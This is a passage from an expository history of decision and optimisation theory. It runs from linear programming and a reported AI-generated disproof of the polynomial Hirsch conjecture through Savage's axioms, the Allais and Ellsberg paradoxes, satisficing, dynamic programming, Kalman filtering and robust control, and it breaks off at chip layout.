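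That answers the charge that the theory is wrong, but it may still have few uses. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right that the world is non-linear, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the non-linear relations that planners meet. Suppose the first two tins of beans cost 3 each and further tins cost 5. The shopper can treat the cheap and expensive tins as two different foods and buy at most two of the cheap ones. The best diet is then four loaves and two cheap tins, which cost 14 in total.

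The same device fails for a bulk discount. If the first two tins cost 3 each and later ones cost 1, the solution will include tins at 1 without the two at 3 that must be bought first. Another difficulty arises when quantities must be whole numbers. With the protein requirement at 9, the optimum is 1.8 loaves and 3.6 tins. Rounding to two loaves and four tins costs 16, but three loaves and three tins are enough and cost 15. Ralph Gomory began a systematic treatment of whole-number problems in 1958.

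Businesses found many problems that were close enough to linear. In 1952 Charnes, Cooper and Mellon used linear programming to blend petroleum products into petrol, and commercial uses soon overtook military ones. Von Neumann's condition is still the right one, but users have to check that their problem meets it, and Dantzig's bouillon cubes show that even an expert in the mathematics can easily miss a failure.

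### How quickly can a computer solve a linear programme?

The simplex method proved much faster than Dantzig had expected. Around 1952 Alan Hoffman's group at the Bureau of Standards compared it with a scheme that von Neumann had proposed, and the simplex method performed clearly better. But in 1970 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programmes on which the classical version needs an exponential number of steps, so that each added variable can double the work.

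Computer scientists call a method *polynomial* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the problem. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial method for linear programming in 1978, but it was too slow to be practical. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial method that was fast enough to use.

These guarantees depended on how many digits the data contained. Changing a price from 2 to 2.0000317 might make Khachiyan's method need more arithmetic operations, even with the same number of foods and nutrients. A *strongly polynomial* method has a limit on its operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The mathematician Stephen Smale put finding one on his list of great open problems. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) solved the case in which each row, or each column, of the table of constraints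 has at most two non-zero entries.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the general problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes it as a 58-page paper with a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's key claims.

The same release settled a question about the simplex method. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether one can always get from any corner to any other in at most n − d steps along the edges, where n is the number of constraints and d the number of variables. The diet has two variables and four constraints, including the two that rule out negative amounts. Going from all beans to all bread takes two steps, which is Hirsch's limit.

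Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5 per cent more steps than Hirsch's limit allows. This left open the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in n and d. In February 2026 *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still described it as the central open problem in the area. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. OpenAI's paper disproves it with shapes on which the shortest route between two corners can exceed any polynomial limit.

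No rule for choosing the next corner can therefore make the traditional simplex method run in polynomial time in every case. The new algorithm for linear programming is compatible with this, because an algorithm need not travel along the edges. The result about the simplex method has little practical effect. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Commercial software also departs from the textbook method, for instance by shifting the limits slightly. Huiberts notes earlier work proving that simplex methods which do this run in polynomial time.

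Neither result removes a limitation that concerned Dantzig from early on. A linear programme takes its prices and requirements as known, but the Air Force had to plan months ahead without knowing what it would need. In 1955 he proposed a version for uncertain data, later called stochastic programming. Around 1990 he wrote that the problem he had started with, planning over time under uncertainty, was still unsolved.

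## Savage's axioms and the first objections to them, 1951–1961

Dantzig's programmes for uncertain data and Wald's Bayes rules both required probabilities that neither method supplied. Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, proposed to find them in people's choices. He proved that if someone's choices satisfy certain conditions, those choices reveal how likely that person thinks each event is and how much each outcome is worth to them.

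### Probability as the price of a bet

Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which they would bet on it. A person's bets are incoherent if someone can combine them into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses that person money whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti proved, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, that bets are coherent if and only if the odds obey the laws of probability.

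Suppose the doctor will pay 40 for a ticket worth 100 if the patient is ill, and 70 for one worth 100 if the patient is healthy. A bookmaker sells the doctor both for 110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the doctor loses 10 either way. If the prices are instead 40 and 50, and the doctor is equally willing to sell at them, the bookmaker buys both tickets for 90 and collects 100. The doctor avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 100.

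The argument works only if the doctor will buy or sell at the same price, and will accept two bets together if each is acceptable alone. A cautious doctor might buy the first ticket at 30 but sell it only at 50, and buy the second at 50 but sell it only at 70. Nobody could make a certain profit from those prices. Prices can also be coherent without being sensible. If a doctor prices the tickets at 1 and 99, the bookmaker cannot make a certain profit, even if half of all such patients are ill.

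### Savage's postulates

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage started from preferences between acts instead of from prices. An act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. To find out whether a cook thinks a brown egg or a white egg is more likely to be good, he would ask her to pick one and offer her a dollar if it turns out to be good. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one.

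Four of his seven postulates do most of the work:

- *Ordering*: the person can compare any two acts, and the preferences never run in a circle.
- *Sure thing*: if two acts have the same consequence in some states, that shared consequence does not affect the choice between them.
- *Stable values*: learning which event has happened does not change which consequences the person prefers.
- *Stable beliefs*: the event on which the person would stake a prize does not depend on the size of the prize.

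Savage's other axioms require that the person prefers at least one thing to another, that the world can be divided into sufficiently unlikely events, and that the sure-thing idea extends to acts with infinitely many consequences.

Savage explained the *sure-thing principle* with a businessman who is thinking of buying property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy even though he does not know who will win. The principle plays the same role for acts as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom plays for lotteries.

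A common defence of the ordering postulate is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with C, they pay $1 to swap it for B, another $1 to swap B for A, and another $1 to swap A for C. They now have C again but are $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Unlike a Dutch book, in which the bets are held together, a money pump needs a series of exchanges. It works only if the person's preferences stay fixed and they consider each exchange separately, because someone who sees where the exchanges lead can refuse the first one.

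Savage's own defence was more modest. When he noticed that his preferences formed a circle, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. He admitted that he could not really refute someone who felt no such discomfort.

### What the theorem proves

The postulates allow us to measure a belief. Suppose the doctor regards 100 numbered cards as equally likely to be drawn, and can choose between winning a prize if the patient is ill and winning the same prize if the card drawn is numbered 1 to n. If the doctor prefers to bet on the illness when n is 19 but on the cards when n is 21, the doctor's probability of illness is about 20 per cent. Once every event has a probability, each act becomes a lottery, and we can measure utilities as before, using gambles between the best and worst outcomes.

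By Savage's theorem, anyone who satisfies the postulates chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one utility scale, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility. Their choices determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities once the scale's two arbitrary end points are chosen. This seems to remove Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because a manufacturer who satisfies the postulates has a probability for the success of the new factory even with no similar cases to count. But the theorem does not show that this probability is accurate, and two people with the same information can satisfy every postulate and still disagree.

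### From Wald's statistics to the Bayesian agent

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, shows that Savage set out to complete Wald's programme, not to give economics a model of human beings. Savage reasoned that if statistics is about choosing actions, it needs an account of rational choice. He gave one in the first half of his book. In the second half, he tried to use it to justify the standard tests and estimates, whose inventors had mostly rejected personal probabilities.

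Savage intended Wald's minimax rule to connect the two halves, and interpreted it as a compromise for a group whose members agree on the losses but not on the probabilities. Suppose one consultant thinks the patient has a 5 per cent chance of being ill and another thinks 50 per cent. With the losses from the first example, the first consultant expects treating to be worse than withholding the drug by 5.5, and the second expects withholding it to be worse than treating by 35. If they must choose one of the two, Savage's group rule is to treat, because the largest sacrifice either consultant makes is then 5.5 rather than 35.

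Savage's plan to justify the standard methods failed. He could not, for instance, find a good use for interval estimates, which give a range for an unknown quantity. He thought the range could only satisfy the idle curiosity of someone who has to act on a single figure. The book ends without a conclusion. In the 1972 preface, he wrote that "Freud alone could explain" how his promise to justify these methods had survived so many revisions. By then he considered minimax rules and most significance tests ill-founded.

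The *Bayesian* agent survived. This agent has a probability for everything unknown, revises it by Bayes's theorem as evidence arrives, and maximises expected utility. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the doctor's earlier test will be positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. After a positive result, a Bayesian doctor therefore raises the probability of illness from 10 per cent to 80/170, or 47 per cent. The Dutch book above does not require this revision because it concerns bets made at one time. Shalizi's *Decision Theory* recommends a 1990 paper by Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos on why Dutch books do not oblige rational people to be Bayesians.

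Giocoli finds it puzzling that economists adopted the theory so readily, since Savage had meant it to advise statisticians. He conjectures that it appealed to economists because they already defined rationality as consistency, which Savage extended to beliefs. He also suggests that business schools needed a method for managers who had neither known probabilities nor proper samples. At Harvard, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer taught such managers a Bayesian method. Either way, economists turned a standard for checking one's own decisions into a description of how other people behave.

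### Allais's lottery tickets

Maurice Allais challenged the theory at a conference in Paris in 1952. His best-known example has two pairs of gambles, which we can describe with 100 numbered lottery tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs, and 100 million was then about $285,000.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
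| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose 1A over 1B because they prefer a certain fortune to a gamble with a small chance of getting nothing. They also choose 2B over 2A, because a 10 per cent chance of winning seems almost as good as an 11 per cent chance and the prize in 2B is five times as big.

No utility function fits both choices. Give 0 francs a utility of 0 and 500 million a utility of 1, and let u be the utility of 100 million. Preferring 1A means that u is greater than 0.10 + 0.89u, so 0.11u is greater than 0.10. Preferring 2B means that 0.10 is greater than 0.11u, which contradicts the first inequality. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. In the table, the last column is the same for both gambles within each pair, and without that column the two pairs are identical.

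Savage at first made the common choices. After looking at the tickets in this way, he kept 1A but switched from 2B to 2A, and said he had corrected an error. *The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes his analogy of a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any more. The man then realises that he would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

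The analogy shows that a preference can depend on how a choice is presented and can change on reflection, but not that everyone who reflects will agree with Savage. Allais treated the considered choices of reasonable people as evidence about what rationality is, so an axiom that conflicted with them might need correcting. A defender of the axiom can reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is a worse outcome than winning nothing in the second pair. That would make the choices consistent with the axiom, but it explains them only if someone measures the difference separately, as with Row's resentment in the RAND experiment.

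Breaking the principle can also cost money. Suppose someone with the common preferences has 2A and pays a small fee to exchange it for 2B. They then learn whether their ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, they win nothing and have lost the fee. If it is, and they now prefer a certain 100 million to a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, they pay another fee to go back to 2A. Either way, they would have done better to keep 2A. If they instead prefer the chance of 500 million at that point, a trader can exploit them in the same way by giving them 1B first and then offering 1A. As with the money pump, the scheme fails against someone who foresees the second exchange and refuses the first, or who sticks to a plan.

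### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles have known probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, disputed the claim that people act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* classes this as "inside criticism" because Ellsberg accepted Savage's subjective approach in principle.

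An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer winning $100 on red (I) to winning it on black (II), and winning it on black or yellow (IV) to winning it on red or yellow (III). The first choice implies that they consider red more probable than black. The second implies that they consider black or yellow more probable than red or yellow, and therefore black more probable than red. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the utility of $100. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because both bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn.

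Ellsberg had questioned colleagues informally rather than run a controlled experiment, so his paper is poor evidence of how common these choices are. But it shows that people who understood the axioms could still choose to violate them. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, while Raiffa broke them, felt guilty and went back to analyse his choices further. Savage was among those who persisted in breaking them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

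Ellsberg called the missing factor *ambiguity*, which is high when information about the chances is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. He proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected utility under any reasonable estimate. The more confident the person is in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose $100 has a utility of 6, the best estimate is that each colour is equally likely, and the person gives that estimate a weight of a quarter.

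| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest reasonable value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II (black) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| III (red or yellow) | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores fit the common choices. Wald's minimax criterion does not explain those choices, because the worst possible prize is $0 for every bet. If a sample from the urn raises the weight on the best estimate to three-quarters, bet II scores 1.5 and bet III scores 3.5, so the preferences for I over II and for IV over III become weaker.

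A follower of Savage would object that the best estimate already allows for the bad possibilities, so the rule counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious person replies that the estimate deserves little weight when so little information supports it. Ellsberg also pointed out that his rule tends to favour familiar actions over innovations. A doctor who used it might keep prescribing an old drug with well-known side effects, even if the best estimate for a new one was somewhat better.

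### Theories that drop an axiom

Later theorists built precise alternatives by giving up one postulate or another. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory in which a person has a set of priors and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across those priors. In Ellsberg's example, this means ranking the bets by the middle column of scores, which gives the common choices.

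The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead allows Allais's choices. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose 0, 100 and 500 million francs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and a cautious person squares the chances. Gamble 1A is worth 1, and 1B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second pair, 2A is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and 2B is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the person chooses 1A and 2B.

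In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak answers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who argue that money is itself a gamble over what it will eventually buy, and that her theory has difficulty producing Allais's choices once money is treated this way. As its title indicates, *REU maximizers choose dominated options* objects that people who follow the theory will sometimes choose an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some.

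Savage considered relaxing the ordering postulate to allow some pairs of acts to be incomparable, but guessed that this would be "a blind alley". Truman Bewley later developed such a theory, in which people keep what they have unless a change looks better under every probability distribution they take seriously. Shalizi notes that this inertia rules out some money pumps. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that even Allais's dispute with Savage could be refocused on whether preferences may be circular and whether only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter.

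These theories describe the awkward choices better than Savage's does, partly because they have more adjustable parameters. They are less convincing as advice, since a person who breaks the sure-thing principle has to plan ahead to avoid the kind of loss that Allais's tickets made possible.

### Small worlds

Savage recognised that people could not fully follow his theory, whatever their preferences. The theory treats a whole life as one decision, in which a person considers every possible plan and every possible state of the world, then chooses once. He summed this up as "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with the proverb that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. Taken to its extreme, he wrote, looking before you leap is "utterly ridiculous", and nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

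In practice, people apply the theory to a *small world*, a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions between states. The doctor's table describes a small world, since each number in it stands for a long and uncertain future. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

He also proved that a small world can satisfy every postulate and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one equally likely, and a convertible would be worth 30 to her in a sunny summer and 10 in a rainy one. A bet on sun with the convertible as the prize is then worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and a bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An observer who treats the car as a prize of fixed value will conclude that she thinks sun three times as likely as rain, and will put her probability of sun at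 75 per cent. Her choices between bets for the car are consistent, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from them.

Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". Describing the outcomes more fully would help, such as "driving with the roof down in July" instead of "a convertible", but each added detail makes the world larger. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and argues that Bayesian theory is not enough for other problems.

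### Simon and the good-enough price

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, based his account of choice on what people can know and compute. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that anyone performs the calculations of the standard theory in a choice of any complexity. He estimated that the next 16 moves in the middle of a chess game could follow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He could analyse two such positions by examining fewer than 100 sequences in each, because he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

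Simon's alternative, which he soon named *satisficing*, is to set an *aspiration level*, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. The aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't. Simon compared this to a linear programme in which the planner adds a minimum payoff to the constraints and stops at any plan that meets them all. A shopper willing to spend 15 on the diet could stop at three loaves and three tins, without discovering that two loaves and three tins cost only 13.

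A satisficer choosing a job needs no common scale for salary, climate and prestige, since each can have its own minimum. But the outcome depends heavily on the aspiration level and the order in which the options appear. A seller who accepts $15,000 may never hear from a buyer who would have paid $25,000. Many economists were unimpressed for a different reason. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed this kind of research outside economics.

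### Is stopping early just another optimum?

Defenders of maximisation can reply that searching is costly, so a rational person stops before finding the best option. Suppose the seller gets one offer a month, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each month of waiting costs $1,250. Half of all offers exceed $15,000, by $2,500 on average, so turning down $15,000 to wait for one more offer gains $1,250 on average, which equals the cost of waiting. The best rule is therefore to accept the first offer of at least $15,000, so a seller who seems to be satisficing may be maximising.

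Simon knew this argument and derived a similar rule in an appendix. He answered that people generally don't know the costs and probabilities it requires. If waiting costs $200 a month instead of $1,250, the best acceptance price is $18,000. If offers never exceed $14,000, a seller who holds out for $15,000 will wait for ever. Simon's seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities. A Bayesian seller could also learn from the offers, but would first need a prior over all the patterns they might follow.

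The calculation also takes effort, so the seller must decide how much of it to do. Working out the best amount is another calculation that takes effort, and so on without end. Savage had noticed the problem in 1954. He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that the person must choose, but suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regress".

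Optimising can still be useful despite the regress. A seller can calculate an acceptance price once and stop there if experience suggests that further work would add little. But in deciding to stop, the seller judges that the calculation is good enough, which is what Simon said people do. An outsider can still compare rules, too. An estate agent with records of a thousand sales could find out which simple rule earns sellers the most, and Simon agreed that such comparisons need a broader standard than the rules themselves. Maximisation is therefore easier to defend as a way for someone with such records to assess rules than as an instruction to a seller who has only one house and three offers to go on.

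## Decisions over time: dynamic programming and optimal control, 1950–1989

A seller who turns down an offer for a house today has to decide again next month. In 1949 Richard Bellman, an American mathematician spending the summer at RAND, began to work on chains of decisions like this. His method, *dynamic programming*, starts with the last decision and works backwards.

### When to repair a machine

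A factory owner has a machine that earns 10 in each period it runs and then has a 30 per cent chance of breaking. A broken machine earns nothing unless the owner pays 12 at the start of a period to repair it, after which it runs as before.

With one period left, a repair costs 12 and brings in only 10, so the owner should leave the machine broken. With two periods left, a good machine earns 10 now and has a 70 per cent chance of earning 10 again, which makes it worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. Repairing a broken one therefore gains 17 − 12 = 5.

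| Periods left | Value of a good machine | Value of a broken one if repaired now | Value if left broken now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 11.4 | 5 |

Each row uses the values in the row above. With three periods left, for example, a good machine is worth 10 + 0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 5 = 23.4. An owner who looked only at the current period would never pay for a repair.

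In general, let Vₙ(s) be the most that someone in state s can expect to earn with n periods left. Bellman's equation is

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate gain from action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads to state s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) derived equations of this kind from his *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision is, the later ones must be the best for the state it leads to. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state and time. Over ten periods, the owner could follow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies for repairs, but Bellman's method finds the best with ten comparisons.

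One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single delicate digging machine. Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units of gold and Bonanza 300. Each dig extracts a fifth of the gold left in the mine, unless the machine breaks for good and extracts nothing. The chance of a break is 10 per cent in Anaconda and 30 per cent in Bonanza, so the first dig would yield 18 units on average in Anaconda and 42 in Bonanza. But the best policy is to dig in the mine with the higher score, which is the average yield divided by the chance of losing the machine. Anaconda starts with a score of 180 and Bonanza with 140. The owner should therefore dig twice in Anaconda, which lowers its score to 115, and then move to Bonanza. Bellman warned that this simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

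Bellman says in his memoirs, excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Secretary of Defense Wilson, who hated the word "research". The dates don't fit, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in the title of a 1952 paper.

### Too many states

Dynamic programming requires computing a value for every state. Suppose a factory has 30 machines and one mechanic, whose best job depends on which machines are broken. Each combination of working and broken machines is a state, so there are 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. If the owner records ten degrees of wear for each machine, there are 10³⁰. Mathematicians call this rapid growth in the number of states the *curse of dimensionality*. Bellman had greatly reduced the number of plans to compare, but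 a plan still had to cover every state. Reinforcement learning, a later branch of artificial intelligence, estimates the values from experience instead of computing them all.

Bellman also recognised that faster computers alone would not solve the problems of society. When people asked why mathematics could help to reach the moon but not to solve these problems, he answered that nobody knew how to describe a society, predict the consequences of decisions or make the objectives reasonably precise.

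### Kalman's regulator and filter

In 1960 the Hungarian-born engineer Rudolf Kalman published solutions to a class of problems in which a few numbers can replace the table. Suppose a spacecraft is a distance x off course. In each period the controller makes a correction u, and then a random disturbance w moves the spacecraft, so the new distance is x + u + w. The penalty for each period is u² for fuel plus the square of the new distance.

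Without the disturbance, a controller with one correction left minimises u² + (x + u)². The best choice is u = −x/2, which costs x²/2. With two corrections left, the future cost is half the square of the new distance, so the controller minimises u² + 1.5(x + u)² and chooses u = −0.6x. With three left it chooses −0.615x, and with many left about −0.618x. The lowest cost is always a multiple of x², so the computer stores that multiple instead of a value for every possible distance. A craft with ten state variables needs only 55 such numbers. The disturbance adds to the average cost, but if it averages zero and is unrelated to past disturbances, it doesn't change the best correction.

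Bellman had noticed the Riccati equation, which updates these numbers, but saved it for a student's thesis. The student chose not to pursue it, and Kalman and others published their results first.

The controller rarely knows x exactly. Kalman's *filter* predicts x from the previous estimate, then moves the prediction towards each new measurement by an amount that depends on how reliable each of the two is. Suppose the prediction is 10, with an average squared error of 4, and the instrument reads 18, with an average squared error of 12. The filter moves 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, of the way to the reading, and estimates 12. The controller then corrects by 0.618 × 12, or about 7.4.

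Engineers call the combination *LQG control*, for linear equations, quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Under these assumptions, they can design the filter and the correction rule separately, and the two together are optimal.

Stanley Schmidt, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, needed a way to navigate a spacecraft to the moon and back. *Honoring a legacy algorithm* (Song, 2016) reports that Schmidt had difficulty understanding Kalman's paper but believed it was the answer. He adapted Kalman's linear equations to the spacecraft's nonlinear motion, and according to SpaceRef, his team had put the adaptation to practical use by the following summer. A version of it flew on Apollo 11. The method was fast because each new estimate needed only the previous one and the latest measurement.

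Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* gives several reasons for LQG's popularity. The method automated design, handled systems with many inputs and outputs, and showed engineers the best achievable performance. Aerospace engineers also often had good models. The laws of motion for a spacecraft are far better known than those for an economy, but economists also had a tutorial on the method by 1972, Athans's *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*.

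### Doyle's counterexample

No model is exact, so engineers want to know how far a real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. They call this the *margin*. The optimal regulator for a continuous-time system has a large margin if it can measure every state variable directly. The system stays stable if the controls are half as strong as the designer assumed, or stronger by any factor.

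Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked whether any such guarantee survives when a filter has to estimate the state. The complete abstract is "There are none." John Doyle, who did the work for the American company Honeywell, proved this with a system of just two variables, both unstable without control. The controller measures only one of them. Let m be the actual strength of the controls divided by the assumed strength. The system can be stable only if

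m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances, and q is the weight the designer puts on errors relative to control effort. If both are 60, then d and f are both 10, and the system becomes unstable when the controls are more than 1 per cent stronger than assumed. This margin shrinks towards zero as σ and q rise, yet engineers had often raised them to improve their designs. Even with σ and q near zero, the margin is only 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

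The filter causes the problem because it uses the assumed strength to predict the effect of each correction. If the prediction is wrong, its estimate of the variable it can't measure is wrong, and so is the next correction.

Doyle's counterexample rules out a guaranteed margin for LQG controllers, but it doesn't show that most of them are fragile. He concluded that designers must check the margin of each one. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model to increase the margin, with some loss of optimality. Whether this works depends on where the noise enters. In his example, increasing the noise already in the model reduces the margin, but adding strong noise only where the controls act can restore most of the margin lost by using the filter.

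### Stein on unstable systems

In his December 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein, also of Honeywell, told a conference of control engineers that their growing devotion to abstract mathematics was dangerous. The printed version, Stein (2003), includes notes on what happened afterwards.

Stein began with the example of balancing a stick on the hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a very short one is impossible because it falls faster. A small tilt grows at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the stick's length. With a one-foot stick, the tilt doubles in about an eighth of a second.

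The engineer Hendrik Bode had found a limit on what any controller can do about this. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback helps, and a value above 1 means that it makes things worse. For a system with one source of instability, and a stabilising controller that adds none of its own,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp

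For a system that is stable without control, the total is zero. Stein called this total "dirt". A designer who reduces disturbances at one frequency digs a hole there and has to pile the dirt at another frequency, where disturbances grow. An unstable system comes with extra dirt. Real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below Ω. Even if the designer spreads the extra dirt evenly over that range, disturbances there become e^(πp/Ω) times as large.

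The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its instability grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, about the same as that of a one-foot stick balanced upright. Its flexing body and the speed of its computers limited the available bandwidth, Ω, to about 40 radians per second. Even if the controller spread the unavoidable amplification evenly across those frequencies, it would magnify disturbances 1.6 times. The pilot also needed good control over slow movements, which raised the figure to about 1.75. Several teams had started with modern optimisation methods and did not accept that the limit was real until late in the project, after heated arguments. The military standard required a phase margin, a measure of tolerance for delay, of 45 degrees, but Stein calculated that at most about 35 was possible. The X-29 flew only because officials relaxed the standard, and it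 completed 374 test flights without incident.

Instability is also more dangerous when the controls reach their limits. A wing flap has a maximum speed, and once an unstable aircraft needs a faster correction, the deviation keeps growing. A prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed on landing on 2 February 1989. When Stein spoke, he had only press reports attributing the crash to these limits, but he confirmed in later notes that they were involved. Saab redesigned the control system, but another Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before a further redesign succeeded.

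Stein's most serious example was the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Rules prohibited running the reactor for long in this condition, but the operators were able to switch off the circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When the power began to rise, the automatic controls inserted the available rods at full speed, but this was too slow. Later investigations found that the rods also briefly strengthened the reaction as they went in, a fault Stein did not mention.

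The X-29 is the best evidence for Stein's complaint about formal methods, because a short calculation revealed a limit that the designers' mathematics had obscured. Neither accident shows that optimal control is inherently unsafe. Chernobyl's designers relied on written rules where they needed equipment that operators couldn't override.

### Robust control: an opponent in the loop

During the 1980s Doyle and others developed *robust control*, which looks for a controller that performs acceptably across a range of possible systems and disturbances. In H-infinity control, one important branch, the designer treats the disturbance as an opponent's move instead of random noise. Lyapunov, in *Statistical game*, traces this approach to Wald's games against nature.

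Suppose the spacecraft is 9 units off course with one correction left, and an opponent can push it by any amount w, with a penalty of 2w². The controller chooses a correction u to minimise u² + (9 + u + w)² − 2w², and the opponent chooses w to maximise it. The opponent's best push equals the distance the controller leaves uncorrected, so the controller should correct by 6 units, instead of the 4.5 that would be best without an opponent.

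| Size of correction | Cost with no push | Cost with the worst push, minus the opponent's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 40.5 | 60.75 |
| 6 | 45 | 54 |

The robust correction gives a higher loss in calm conditions and a lower loss in the worst conditions. If the opponent's penalty for a push of size w were less than w², the loss would have no upper limit, whatever the controller did. In larger problems, designers look for the smallest penalty that still keeps the loss finite, because that penalty sets a limit on how much the system can magnify any disturbance.

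They can treat an error in the model in a similar way. If the controls may be up to 10 per cent stronger or weaker than assumed, the difference acts like a disturbance no larger than a tenth of the control signal. If the rest of the system magnifies that disturbance by a factor of less than ten on its way back to the controls, the disturbance shrinks each time round the loop and the system remains stable.

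Designers still have to decide how large the errors might be. If they allow for too little error, the guarantee may not cover the real aircraft. If they allow for too much, the controller will be sluggish or may not exist. Robust control cannot remove Bode's dirt either, and Stein included H-infinity among the methods that can distract designers from it.

### Simulated annealing and the layout of chips

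Chip designers had an easier task in one respect, because the parts of a chip stay where the designer puts them, but there were far more possible arrangements than they could check. A processor module in IBM's 3081 computer had 98 chips and 100 places to put them, which allows more than 10¹⁵⁷ layouts. The designers wanted short wires, to carry signals quickly, and not too many wires in one area.

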